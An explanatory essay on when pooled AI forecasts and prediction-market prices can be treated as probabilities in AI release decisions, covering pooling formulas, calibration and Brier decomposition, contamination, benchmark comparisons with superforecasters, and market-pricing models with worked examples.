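# When Pooled AI Forecasts Can Be Trusted as Probabilities in AI Oversight Decisions

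## What a pooled AI forecast is, and three ways to read it

An AI forecaster is a system, built around a large language model, that answers a question about the future with a probability. A pooled AI forecast combines several such answers to the same question into one number, either by averaging them or by letting the systems bet against one another. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) traces the practice of averaging experts' probabilities back at least to 1961. A regulator, or the safety board of an AI company, can now put a question such as "will this system cause a serious incident?" to a hundred AI forecasters in an afternoon. The resulting number might measure at least three things, and whether the board may treat it as a probability depends on which one it measures.

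### How an AI forecaster works

The simplest AI forecaster is a language model with only a prompt. Most current ones add a scaffold, a program that guides the model's research, including what to search for, which tools to use, and when to start a sub-agent (another copy of a model that works on one part of the question). Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes one run of a commercial system from FutureSearch, on whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had started three sub-agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes, at a cost of $8, it produced a forecast of 7% and cited 212 sources. A rival system's forecast was 8.8%. A human superforecaster, someone with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, said 5 to 10%, depending on how one interpreted an ambiguity in the question.

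That ambiguity doubled her answer, which is why the wording of the question matters so much for pooling. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines an event forecast as the probability of the event given the information available before the moment of decision. It treats a resolution date and a rule for settling whether the event happened as part of the question. Without a shared rule, forecasters may be answering different questions, and the average of their answers is then not the probability of any single event.

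Many AI forecasters already combine several forecasts internally. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several agents search the news separately and each produce a probability. A supervisor agent looks for where they disagree, searches further on those points and gives a single probability, which a statistical correction then adjusts. The team used several agents because single runs were unstable. An agent could miss a key article or rely on the wrong base rate, and the model's randomness occasionally produced an outlier. When a language model simply read all the forecasts and wrote a final one, it did worse than the plain average because it gave the outliers too much weight. Other designs don't use a language model for the final step. In *LEAP* (2026), the model only judges how strongly each piece of evidence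 bears on the question, and an explicit calculation turns those judgments into a probability.

The best of these systems now perform about as well as the best human forecasters. In the summer 2026 contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the top ten bots by 0.26 points per question, but the difference was far from statistically significant (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

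### Two ways to combine the answers

One way to pool forecasts is with a formula, such as the linear pool or the log-odds pool. The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities, usually with equal weights. The log-odds pool converts each probability p to ln(p/(1−p)), averages the results and converts the average back to a probability. The two can differ noticeably. If one forecast is 10% and another is 50%, the linear pool gives 30%. The log-odds pool in effect takes the geometric mean of the odds, here 1/9 and 1, which gives odds of 1/3, or a probability of 25%.

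The other way to pool forecasts is a prediction market. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes the usual contract, which pays $1 if the event happens and $0 if it does not. An agent that assigns the event a 40% probability expects to gain 10 cents on each contract it buys at 30 cents, so it buys and pushes the price up. People then quote the price as the market's probability.

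*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) gives a small working example. Ten AI agents start with $100 each and trade in random order, for three rounds per question, against an automated market maker (a program that always quotes a price and moves it by a fixed formula after each trade). An agent bets only if its stated confidence in the outcome it predicts exceeds that outcome's current price, and it stakes a larger share of its money when the gap is wider. Winnings carry over through 50 questions, so agents with a good record end up with more money and more influence on the price. An equal-weight average would give every agent the same influence regardless of its record.

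### Calibration, scores and the base rate

A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If it gives each of 200 events a 10% chance, about 20 should happen. Calibration is a property of a series of forecasts, so a single outcome cannot show that a 10% forecast was miscalibrated.

The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 30% scores 0.09 if the event does not happen and 0.49 if it does. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always gives a probability of 50% scores exactly 0.25. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of their individual scores.

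Because the Brier score squares the difference between forecast and outcome, a forecaster cannot expect a better score than the one it gets by reporting the probability it believes. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a scoring rule with this property proper. For example, a forecaster that believes an accident has a 30% chance of happening has an expected Brier score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21 if it reports 30%. If it reports 10%, its expected score is 0.25, which is worse. If the score were the unsquared distance between forecast and outcome, the same forecaster would expect 0.42 from reporting 30% and 0.30 from reporting zero. Training or paying forecasters on that score would teach them to report zero for every unlikely accident.

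A forecaster can be calibrated without being very useful. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), pointed out that a weather forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain as the forecast every day is perfectly calibrated. To take an invented example, suppose that 50 of 1,000 AI releases lead to a serious incident. One forecaster says 5% every time. Another says 41% for 100 of the releases, of which 41 go wrong, and 1% for the other 900, of which 9 go wrong. Both are calibrated, but only the second helps anybody tell a dangerous release from a safe one. The first lacks what Gneiting and Raftery call sharpness, the concentration of forecasts away from middling values and towards definite ones. The second has a lower, and therefore better, Brier score (0.033 against 0.048), though the gap looks small beside the practical difference.

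### Three readings of the same number

Economists debated a version of this question in 2004, about prediction markets with human traders. People commonly treated the price of a contract as the probability of the event. Manski showed that, in one standard model of traders, the price only narrows their mean belief to an interval. *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, agreed that the price is not the mean belief, but argued that defenders of markets had claimed only that the price predicts the event well.

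A pooled forecast can be read as the forecasters' average belief (the mean-belief reading) or as a frequency, so that events given 10% happen 10% of the time (the frequency reading). The mean-belief reading is true by construction for an equal-weight linear pool of honest answers, except that an AI forecaster whose answer changes from run to run has no single belief to report. The average over many runs is probably the closest thing to one.

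Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, offer another reading, the full-information reading. They define an "oracular" aggregate as the probability one would reach with all the information the forecasters used. No pooling method can do better than this aggregate, and pooling usually can't match it because the person pooling sees the forecasts but not the evidence behind them.

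In their example, a basket holds one fair coin and one with two heads. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters estimate the probability that it is the two-headed one. Each sees a flip come up heads. A two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair coin does so half the time, so each forecaster correctly says 2/3. If both watched the same flip, the best pooled answer is also 2/3. If they watched separate flips, they have seen two heads between them, which a fair coin produces only a quarter of the time, so the best pooled answer rises to 4/5. Both forecasters report 2/3 in either case, so the person pooling the reports can't tell from them which answer is right.

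The same basket, with separate flips and a small change at the end, gives three cases. In each case, a different reading holds and the other two fail.

*Only the mean-belief reading holds.* Both forecasters see heads, and each believes there is a 67% chance that the coin is two-headed, so the pooled forecast is also 67%. But over many repetitions, the coin is two-headed in 80% of the draws where the pooled forecast is 67%, and 80% is also the full-information answer. The average is therefore miscalibrated, even though each forecaster is calibrated alone.

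*Only the frequency reading holds.* The pooled forecast is 50% on every draw, regardless of the flips. It is calibrated because half of all draws produce the two-headed coin. But after two heads, the forecasters' mean belief is 67% and their combined evidence supports 80%.

*Only the full-information reading holds.* Suppose the basket holds four fair coins for every two-headed one, but everyone assumes equal numbers. The forecasters see two heads between them, and the pool combines the flips correctly to reach 80%, the best answer available from what they know. Their mean belief is still 67%, and the coin turns out to be two-headed only 50% of the time.

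| What the pool announces after two heads | Number | Mean belief | How often it comes true | Best estimate from both flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average of the two reports | 67% | 67% | 80% | 80% |
| The base rate, on every draw | 50% | 67% | 50% | 80% |
| Both flips combined, under a wrong assumption about the basket | 80% | 67% | 50% | 80% |

The last case occurs only when the forecasters make a mistaken assumption. If they are right about how evidence relates to outcomes, the full-information estimate is calibrated and sharper than anything else the pool could produce. One can check an assumption about the coins by looking in the basket, but for a new AI system the corresponding fact is the rate at which systems of this kind cause incidents, and nobody may know that rate. If the forecasters all made the same error about it, even perfect pooling would not correct it.

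An experimenter can test the full-information reading directly by handing out the evidence. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) gave AI agents separate private signals, let them trade, and checked whether the price reached what the signals jointly implied. It did in the easier set-ups but fell short in the harder ones.

### From a probability to a decision

Suppose someone can take a precaution at cost C, and the precaution prevents a loss L that the event would otherwise cause. Acting costs C whatever happens. Not acting costs L with probability p and nothing otherwise, which is pL on average. Acting is therefore the cheaper course when pL > C, that is, when

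p > C/L.

Weather forecasters have long used this rule, which *GenCast* (2023) credits to papers from 1952 and 1977. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) gives the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss, which a user should take whenever the forecast probability exceeds 10%. The rule requires C and L to be in the same unit, even where L includes human suffering, and L must include only the part of the loss that acting prevents. If an incident costs 100 and a delay that costs 6 would avert all of that loss, the threshold is 6%. If the delay would avert only 60 of the 100, the threshold rises to 10%.

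The rule can also be used to measure the value of sharpness. In the example of the thousand releases, with C = 6 and L = 100, the forecaster that always forecasts 5% never triggers a delay, and the 50 incidents cost 5,000. The sharper forecaster triggers 100 delays at a cost of 600 and misses 9 incidents at a cost of 900, for a total of 1,500. With perfect foresight, the total would be 300. On the scale that Palmer and Richardson use, where deciding on the base rate alone scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 1, the sharper forecaster scores about 0.74.

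The derivation treats p as the rate at which incidents follow in cases like the one at hand, so a decision-maker needs at least the frequency reading. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) describes comparing a forecast with C/L without checking its reliability as taking it "at face value". If a pooled forecast is 8%, but only 3% of past cases with that forecast led to incidents, then delaying costs 6 and avoids an expected loss of 3. With a long enough record, the user can correct for this by replacing the quoted figure with the frequency that has gone with it in the past, a common suggestion that Dawid mentions.

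Suppose an overseer must decide whether to release an AI system or delay it. The event being forecast is a serious incident, as defined in writing, within 90 days of release. A delay causes a loss of 6 and would prevent a loss of 100, so the overseer delays if the probability exceeds 6%. The overseer gets forecasts from 100 AI forecasters. Ninety forecast 2% and ten forecast 30%.

Any one of these forecasts would settle the decision by itself. At 2% the expected loss is 2 and the overseer goes ahead with the release; at 30% it is 30 and the overseer delays. No forecast is close to 6%, so the decision depends entirely on how the overseer combines them. The ninety may be runs of one model that read the same few web pages, so that they all rely on the same evidence. The ten may have found a test report that the others missed, or they may share a scaffold that outputs 30% whenever a question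 contains the word "incident". The overseer would receive the same hundred numbers in each case.

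## Calibration, and how AI forecasters score on it

The Brier score penalises miscalibration and rewards the ability to tell dangerous releases from safe ones, so the total alone doesn't show how much each contributed. In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to separate the two.

### Splitting the Brier score

Put all forecasts of the same probability into one group. Group k contains n_k forecasts of probability p_k, and the event happened in a share o_k of them. Across all N forecasts, the event happened in a share o. The Brier score then equals

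Σ (n_k/N)(p_k − o_k)² − Σ (n_k/N)(o_k − o)² + o(1 − o),

or, in words, calibration error minus resolution plus outcome uncertainty.

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency, and it is zero for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. Resolution measures how much the observed frequency differs between groups. It is large when a forecaster has sorted the events that happen and the events that don't into different groups, regardless of the probabilities it gave them. Outcome uncertainty depends only on the questions. It is 0.25 when half the events happen and close to zero when almost none do, so a Brier score of 0.05 can be excellent in the first case and poor in the second.

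A forecaster that always gives the base rate has no calibration error and no resolution, so its score equals the outcome uncertainty. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) used this baseline to assess six older language models, without web search, on 3,000 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On the more recent half of the questions, always giving the base rate would have scored 0.216, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 0.183. The difference of 0.033 is the model's resolution minus its calibration error. It could come from perfect calibration and a resolution of 0.033, or from a resolution of 0.06 and probabilities that were typically 16 points off.

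The difference matters a good deal to the overseer. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 releases lead to a serious incident, and a delay counts as a loss of 6 and an incident as a loss of 100. Suppose a third forecaster sorts the releases exactly as the sharper one did, into 100 dangerous and 900 safer ones, but gives each release in the safer group an 8% chance of a serious incident instead of 1%.

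| Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Cost of acting on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for every release | 0 | 0 | 0.048 | 5,000 |
| 41% for 100, 1% for 900 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.033 | 1,500 |
| 41% for 100, 8% for 900 | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.038 | 6,000 |

The third forecaster has a better Brier score than the one that always gives 5%, but acting on its forecasts costs more. Its 8% forecasts are above the threshold, so the overseer delays all 1,000 releases. Relabelling those forecasts as 1%, their observed frequency, reduces the cost to 1,500. Relabelling can't help the forecaster that always gives 5%, because it puts every release in the same group.

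### Expected calibration error and the choice of bins

Analysts often summarize calibration with a single number, the expected calibration error. Forecasts rarely repeat the same value, so analysts sort them into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%. For each bin, they take the absolute difference between the average forecast and the share of events that happened. The expected calibration error is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. A calibration curve plots each bin's average forecast against the share of events that happened. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal.

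Expected calibration error depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a forecaster gives 2% to 100 events, of which 7 happen, and 8% to another 100, of which 3 happen. In a single bin from 0 to 10%, the average forecast is 5% and 10 of the 200 events happened, also 5%, so the expected calibration error is zero. With bins 5 points wide, each bin has a gap of 5 points, so the error is 5 points. An overseer who trusted the forecasts because of the zero error would delay the safer hundred and release the more dangerous hundred. That would cost 1,300, while ignoring the forecasts and never delaying anything would cost 1,000.

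Narrower bins expose errors like this one but add noise, because each holds fewer forecasts. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 10% to ten events, often none or two of them will happen, and the gap will average 7 points through luck alone. With 1,000 events in the bin, it will average 0.8 points. So a small test can make a good forecaster look bad, and a forecast seller can shrink the reported error by widening the bins. A calibration error is therefore hard to interpret without the bin width. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026), a report on the company's own markets, gives an error under 1 percentage point with 5-point bins. That figure is based on 1,141 markets, or about 57 per bin if each counts once and they are spread evenly. A bin from 5 to 10% would also include forecasts on both sides of the overseer's threshold.

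### Calibrated overall, wrong on one class of questions

Errors can cancel across subjects as well as across probabilities. Suppose a pool gave 8% to each of 1,000 questions and 80 of the events happened, so its calibration looks perfect. But 900 of the questions were about elections and sport, where 77 events happened, and 100 were about AI systems, where 3 did. The relevant frequency for a release decision is 3%, which is on the other side of the threshold from 8%.

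In October 2026, Dickerson, Shinitzky, Peer, Ben-Shachar and Gilead published an analysis of 1,014,122 forecasts in PNAS. The forecasts came from Polymarket and Kalshi, where people trade for real money; Manifold, which uses play money; and Metaculus. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), they covered ten years and twelve subject areas, and people made them hours to years ahead.

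Overall calibration was very good. Events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time, according to the paper's summary, which Tabarrok (2026) quotes in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*. NEWSru.co.il reports that the forecasts were already calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life. They became more accurate as the event approached, mainly because participants got better at telling the events that would happen from those that wouldn't, an improvement in what Murphy calls resolution.

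The exceptions were in areas where people are most likely to use the forecasts. The platforms overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated them for elections. A question about an AI release most resembles a technology question, so a market price of 8% should perhaps be read as a lower probability. How much lower depends on the bias at prices near 8%, which may differ from the bias at 50%. A million forecasts are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because contracts on the same war or product launch tend to resolve together, and a decade contains far fewer independent events than contracts. These are also largely the errors of human crowds, and a pool of AI forecasters could make different ones.

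*The knowability of the future*, a preprint with a nearly identical abstract, concluded that the future may be "statistically knowable" earlier and more broadly than people often assume. Decker (2026) argues in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* that calibration is the wrong standard for this kind of claim, because a market, like Dawid's weather forecaster, can be calibrated and uninformative. If a market gave one team a 100% chance of winning in every sports match and was wrong in 1% of them, it would be slightly miscalibrated, but its Brier score would be 0.01, compared with 0.25 for a market that gave every team a 50% chance.

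Decker's own data partly ease the worry. He compared market prices with other forecasts, including a University of Uppsala model of combat deaths, and only sports-betting odds, which are themselves market prices, did about as well. So the markets seem to have resolution.

Calibration varies with more than subject. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, studied 292 million trades on 327,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts. On Kalshi, four components explained 87% of the variation in calibration: the time left until the event, the subject, the interaction between the two, and the size of the trade. A correction fitted to technology contracts in their last week may therefore be wrong for a forecast made 90 days ahead.

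Checking calibration on questions close to the one at hand is difficult because narrow classes, such as questions about AI releases, contain few settled cases. Estimating the frequency behind a forecast of 8% with a standard error of one point takes about 740 settled questions with that forecast. Even then, an estimate of 8% would be only two standard errors above the 6% threshold.

### Contamination

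Unlike the traders in these studies, an AI forecaster tested on past events sometimes has access to the results, either in its training data or through a search. This problem is called contamination. If a model's training data runs up to June, it probably includes the winner of an election held in May, so asking the model for the probability of that result measures its memory rather than its forecasting skill.

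Suppose a model remembers the answers to 200 of 1,000 test questions, correctly assigns those events 0% or 100%, and has a Brier score of 0.20 on the rest. Its score on the whole test is 0.16, and its calibration at the two ends of the scale looks excellent. On questions about the future, it will score 0.20 and can't rely on memory for its forecasts near 0% and 100%. Instructing a model to ignore what it knows does not solve the problem. Li and colleagues cite research in which models told to forget later events did not behave like models that had never heard of them.

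Search can also leak later information into a test, because a search limited to pages from before a certain date can return a page that has since been updated. Alur and colleagues reported in 2025 that their AIA Forecaster equalled superforecasters on the benchmark ForecastBench, but they tested it on questions that were already settled, and about 1.65% of the search results leaked later information. That share is small and may not have changed the result. Their test on live questions covered only 64 markets, too few to show whether the system was more or less accurate than the market prices.

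Researchers can look for contamination by comparing a model's scores on events from before and after its training data end. Li and colleagues compared questions that resolved by the end of 2024 with questions that resolved from 30 June 2025 onwards, and found no sudden drop. Opus 4.1 actually did better on the later questions, 0.183 against 0.211. That is weak evidence that memory doesn't matter. The two periods contain different questions, and the later ones may simply have been easier. The team also used one pair of dates for every Claude model, although the training data for one of them, Sonnet 4.6, ran to January 2026, so it may have read the answers to some of the "later" questions. (Opus 4.1, whose data ended in March 2025, doesn't have this problem.)

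Another result did show signs of memory. For every Claude model, heavily traded events were no harder to forecast than obscure ones in the earlier period, but they were harder in the later period. This would be expected if the models had read a lot about famous past events but could not have read about new ones.

The more reliable remedy is to ask about events that haven't happened yet and wait for the outcomes. ForecastBench and Metaculus's FutureEval contests do this, which is a good reason to give them more weight than tests on past questions.

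### AI systems against the best human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, runs ForecastBench. Each round has 500 questions, as *The copier line* describes. Half come from data series such as counts of armed conflict or share prices, and half come from forecasting platforms and markets. For the second half, the prompt includes the platform's own recent price. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top one came from the company Cassi AI, with a one-sided p-value of 0.41. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.15 and 0.16 for xAI's entries and 0.14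 for Google DeepMind's. Cassi's system also ranked above the median superforecaster on the market questions, which no AI system had done before.

A high p-value means that the test did not find a difference, and a noisy test will often miss one that exists. The institute cautions that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable with time. It also cautions that the rankings may shift as more questions resolve. Many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, and the institute reads the results as a sign that AI systems are on par with superforecasters, not ahead of them.

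Good Judgment, a company that organises superforecasters, objects more strongly. It has a financial interest in the answer because it sells forecasts to governments, NGOs and companies, as it states in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. In *Not So Fast*, the company argues that the benchmark compares AI systems that keep improving with a single snapshot of human forecasts from July 2024. Those humans worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise as news comes in. The company also complains that some of the "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really data questions.

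The institute concedes the point about the date. The point about teamwork also seems right, so an AI system may have matched superforecasters working alone on the benchmark without matching a good team of them. In a survey that Good Judgment quotes, one respondent also worried that with so many AI entries, one would eventually pass the human mark by chance. This seems less persuasive now that systems from three separate developers are close to the mark.

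Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system only matched the market on US interest-rate decisions, and adds that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on them. In September 2025, for example, they held at 100% for a rate cut while the market stayed in the low 90s, and rates were cut. A single correct forecast of 100% is very little evidence about calibration, since a forecast of 92% would have been just as compatible with the outcome.

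A new round with superforecasters would settle some of this, and the institute planned one for autumn 2026. On 19 November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July announcement as its ForecastBench evidence that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans.

FutureEval avoids the problem of an old baseline because Metaculus gives the same new questions to a team of the best bots and to its professional forecasters. To score each question, Metaculus divides the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, then multiplies the logarithm of that ratio by 100. It averages these scores over the questions, and a negative average means the bots did worse.

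| Contest | Bots' score against professionals | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 0.036 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 0.079 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 0.001 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 0.00001 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.935 |

In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did. By summer 2026 the difference was about 0.3%. The write-up of the spring 2026 contest was already titled *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. The summer result still leaves room for a moderate gap in either direction, because a difference of 0.26 points with a p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3 points, and so a 95% interval of roughly 6 points each way. That interval does rule out a lead like those of early 2025. Both sides in these matches are teams, and a team's size affects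 its score, as the next sections discuss.

Results from the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, support the same conclusion. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot was in first place and AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that the best language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions.

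### How well calibrated the AI systems are

Most of this record is about accuracy. ForecastBench ranks systems by a Brier score adjusted for question difficulty, and FutureEval uses a logarithmic score. Both scores combine calibration with resolution, which is how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Two forecasters can both get a Brier score of 0.10 on the same questions even if one is perfectly calibrated and the other is typically ten points off but has better resolution. So matching superforecasters' scores doesn't show that events these systems forecast at 8% happen about 8% of the time.

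The more direct evidence is older and less favourable. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Nel in which leading models were systematically overconfident on 300 Kalshi questions, and most scored worse than they would have by always forecasting the base rate. Metaculus tried correcting the forecasts of bots from the first half of 2025 with Platt scaling, which replaces the log-odds L of each forecast with a + bL, where a and b are constants fitted to past results. Forecasts move away from 50% if b is greater than 1 and towards it if b is less than 1.

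The correction improved the bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016 on average. Platt scaling changes the probability given to each group of forecasts but not which forecasts are in the group, so resolution stays the same and the whole gain comes from lower calibration error. A gain of 0.016 means the probabilities had typically been at least 13 percentage points off (the square root of 0.016 is about 0.13). The best systems have become far more accurate since then, and some, such as that of Alur and colleagues, now correct their own forecasts this way.

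Such a correction is limited by the record behind it. One pair of constants for all subjects can't remove both an upward bias on technology and a downward bias on elections. It also can't recover the information lost when a bot limits how low or high its forecasts can go, as 38% of the prize-winning bots on Metaculus did in autumn 2025. The limits are probably there because one very confident mistake can erase a season's gains. That makes sense in a contest, but a bot with a floor of 2% gives 2% both to an event it would otherwise put at 1.9% and to one it would put at 0.01%. If the ninety of the overseer's hundred forecasters that gave exactly 2% have such a floor, the overseer can't tell how far below 2% their estimates would otherwise have been.

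## Why a market price can differ from the average belief

Suppose the overseer's hundred forecasters trade with one another instead of reporting their probabilities. The overseer sees only the price of a contract that pays $1 if the release leads to a serious incident. Ninety of the forecasters still believe the probability is 2% and ten believe it is 30%, so their mean belief is 4.8%. The price could be 10 cents, 4.8 cents or less than 3 cents, depending on how much money each forecaster bets. With a threshold of 6%, the overseer would delay the release if the price were 10 cents and go ahead at either of the other two prices.

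### Manski's result

Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, worked out what a price implies about the mean belief by assuming that traders are risk-neutral (they care only about expected profit), take the price as given, and have budgets unrelated to their beliefs. In the simplest version, every trader has the same budget, say $1.

Let π be the price of a Yes contract. A No contract pays $1 if the event doesn't happen, and costs 1 − π. A trader who believes the probability is q expects to get back q/π for each dollar spent on Yes and (1 − q)/(1 − π) for each dollar spent on No. The trader expects to profit only from Yes if q is above π and only from No if q is below π, so it spends its whole dollar on the contract it expects to profit from, however small the difference between q and π.

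Now let S be the share of traders whose beliefs are above the price. For each trader in the market, the Yes side buys S/π contracts and the No side buys (1 − S)/(1 − π). These numbers must be equal, because every Yes contract needs a matching No contract. So

S/π = (1 − S)/(1 − π), which gives S = π.

The price therefore equals the share of traders whose beliefs are above it. In the overseer's pool, ten of the hundred traders have beliefs above any price between 2 and 30 cents, so the price is 10 cents. At that price, the ten buy 10 Yes contracts each and the other ninety buy 1.11 No contracts each, which makes 100 contracts on each side.

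Manski's example was a contract that paid out if Saddam Hussein lost power by June 2003. In October 2002 it traded at 75 cents. Under these assumptions, 75% of the traders thought his chance of losing power by then was above 75%, and the traders' mean belief could have been well above or below 75%.

When the price is π, a share π of traders have beliefs above it and the rest have beliefs below it. The mean belief is lowest when the traders above the price are only just above it and those below are at zero, which gives π × π = π². It is highest when those above are at 100% and those below are only just below the price, which gives π + (1 − π)π = 2π − π². Any mean between these limits is possible. The range is 56% to 94% for the Saddam contract and 1% to 19% for a contract priced at 10 cents.

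The price is always the midpoint of this range, and the range is narrowest near 0 and 1, where Manski calls prices "very informative". This narrowing doesn't help much with a threshold as low as 6%. Under his assumptions, the overseer can be sure that the mean belief is below 6% only if the price is below about 3 cents, and above 6% only if the price is above 24.5 cents.

The result also holds if traders revise their beliefs after seeing the price, as long as no one's belief crosses the price. If every trader's belief moves halfway towards the price, the buyers still buy and the sellers still sell. For the same reason, nobody can tell from the price how much the traders disagree.

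### When the price equals the mean belief

In Manski's model, traders bet their entire budget whenever they disagree with the market price, even slightly. A trader that values a 10-cent contract at 11 cents does this even though it estimates an 89% chance of losing everything. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) replied in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* with a model in which traders also choose how much to bet.

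Their basic trader has logarithmic utility, which means that it values wealth by its logarithm, so that halving its money is as bad as doubling it is good. A trader with wealth y that buys x Yes contracts ends up with y + x(1 − π) if the event happens and y − xπ if it doesn't. It chooses x to maximize

q ln(y + x(1 − π)) + (1 − q) ln(y − xπ).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

x = y(q − π) / (π(1 − π)).

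A negative x means that the trader bets against the event. The size of the bet is proportional to the trader's wealth and to the gap between its belief and the price. In equilibrium the bets for and against balance, so the x's sum to zero. The factor π(1 − π) is the same for everyone and drops out, leaving Σ y(q − π) = 0, or

π = Σ yq / Σ y.

The price is thus the average belief, weighted by wealth. If wealth is equal, or unrelated to belief, the price is the mean belief, which in the overseer's pool is 4.8%. The ten are each 25.2 points above this price and the ninety are each 2.8 points below it, so the total gaps on the two sides are equal (10 × 25.2 = 90 × 2.8). Manski's price is higher because his traders bet their whole budget no matter how far their beliefs are from the price.

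Unequal wealth can also change the overseer's decision. *Prediction Market Bias under Risk Aversion and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (He and Treich, 2017) gives the price under log utility as the mean belief plus a correction, which is the covariance of belief and wealth divided by mean wealth. If each of the ten had 1.5 times as much money as each of the ninety, the price would be exactly 6 cents. With twice as much, it would be 7.1 cents.

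### Other attitudes to risk

Wolfers and Zitzewitz then tried other utility functions, mainly a family in which one number, γ, measures risk aversion. A γ of 0 gives Manski's risk-neutral trader, a γ of 1 gives logarithmic utility, and higher values mean more cautious betting. With beliefs spread evenly over a range of 10 percentage points, the simulated price was usually within one percentage point of the mean belief, although the gap was larger for risk-neutral traders. Doubling the range widened the gaps, but they stayed small at ordinary levels of risk aversion. The gaps were generally very small for prices between 20 and 80 cents.

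The gaps stay small because most of these traders bet almost in proportion to their disagreement with the price, as long as their beliefs are within 10 to 20 points of it. They grow when beliefs are widely dispersed and when the price is near 0 or 1. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also warn, in a footnote, that the reassuring result may fail when beliefs form two separate clusters. The overseer's pool has two clusters 28 points apart and a price near zero, so it is close to the worst case. Their formulas give these prices for the same hundred beliefs and equal wealth:

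| How the traders bet | Price | Overseer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, whole budget (γ = 0) | 10.0 cents | Delay |
| Mildly risk-averse (γ = 1/3) | 9.0 cents | Delay |
| Logarithmic utility (γ = 1) | 4.8 cents | Release |
| More risk-averse (γ = 3) | 3.2 cents | Release |
| Constant absolute risk aversion | 2.7 cents | Release |

The price crosses the threshold when γ is about 0.7. In the last row, the amount a trader is willing to risk doesn't depend on its wealth. *Price Reaction to Information with Heterogeneous Beliefs and Wealth Effects* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) shows that the price in such a market is a log-odds pool of the traders' beliefs, with more weight on traders who tolerate more risk. So a market can reproduce either standard averaging formula: the linear pool if the traders have logarithmic utility and equal wealth, or the equal-weight log-odds pool if they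 have constant and equal absolute risk aversion.

He and Treich proved that logarithmic utility is the only kind that makes the price equal the mean belief for every possible set of beliefs. They also proved that when beliefs are spread symmetrically around their mean, a γ below 1 pulls the price towards 50 cents and a γ above 1 pushes it away, as in the table. This rule can fail when beliefs are asymmetric. In one of their examples, γ is 1/2, three-quarters of the traders believe the probability is 10% and the rest believe it is 90%. The mean belief is 30%, so the rule predicts a price above 30 cents, but the actual price is 27.2 cents.

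Evidence from human traders favours Wolfers and Zitzewitz. They compared prediction market prices for American football games with the average probabilities given by players in a contest, which had an average of 1,320 players per game. The prices were close to the average forecasts but slightly further from 50 cents, and a γ of about 5 fitted them best. (In the overseer's pool, a γ of 5 would give a price of 2.9 cents.) A comparison of surveyed beliefs about the stock market with option prices fitted a γ of 1 or 2. Manski's model fitted neither set of data. Wolfers and Zitzewitz admit that this is a rough way to measure risk aversion, because the people who stated the beliefs weren't the ones who set the prices.

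Manski suggested that his assumptions might be a "best-case scenario" for interpreting prices, but Wolfers and Zitzewitz called them a "worst-case scenario". His traders, who stake their whole budget on any perceived advantage, are more plausible in a market that caps what people can bet. The Iowa Electronic Markets limited each trader to $500, as Ottaviani and Sørensen mention, and somebody with $50,000 in the bank might well bet the whole $500 on a small perceived advantage.

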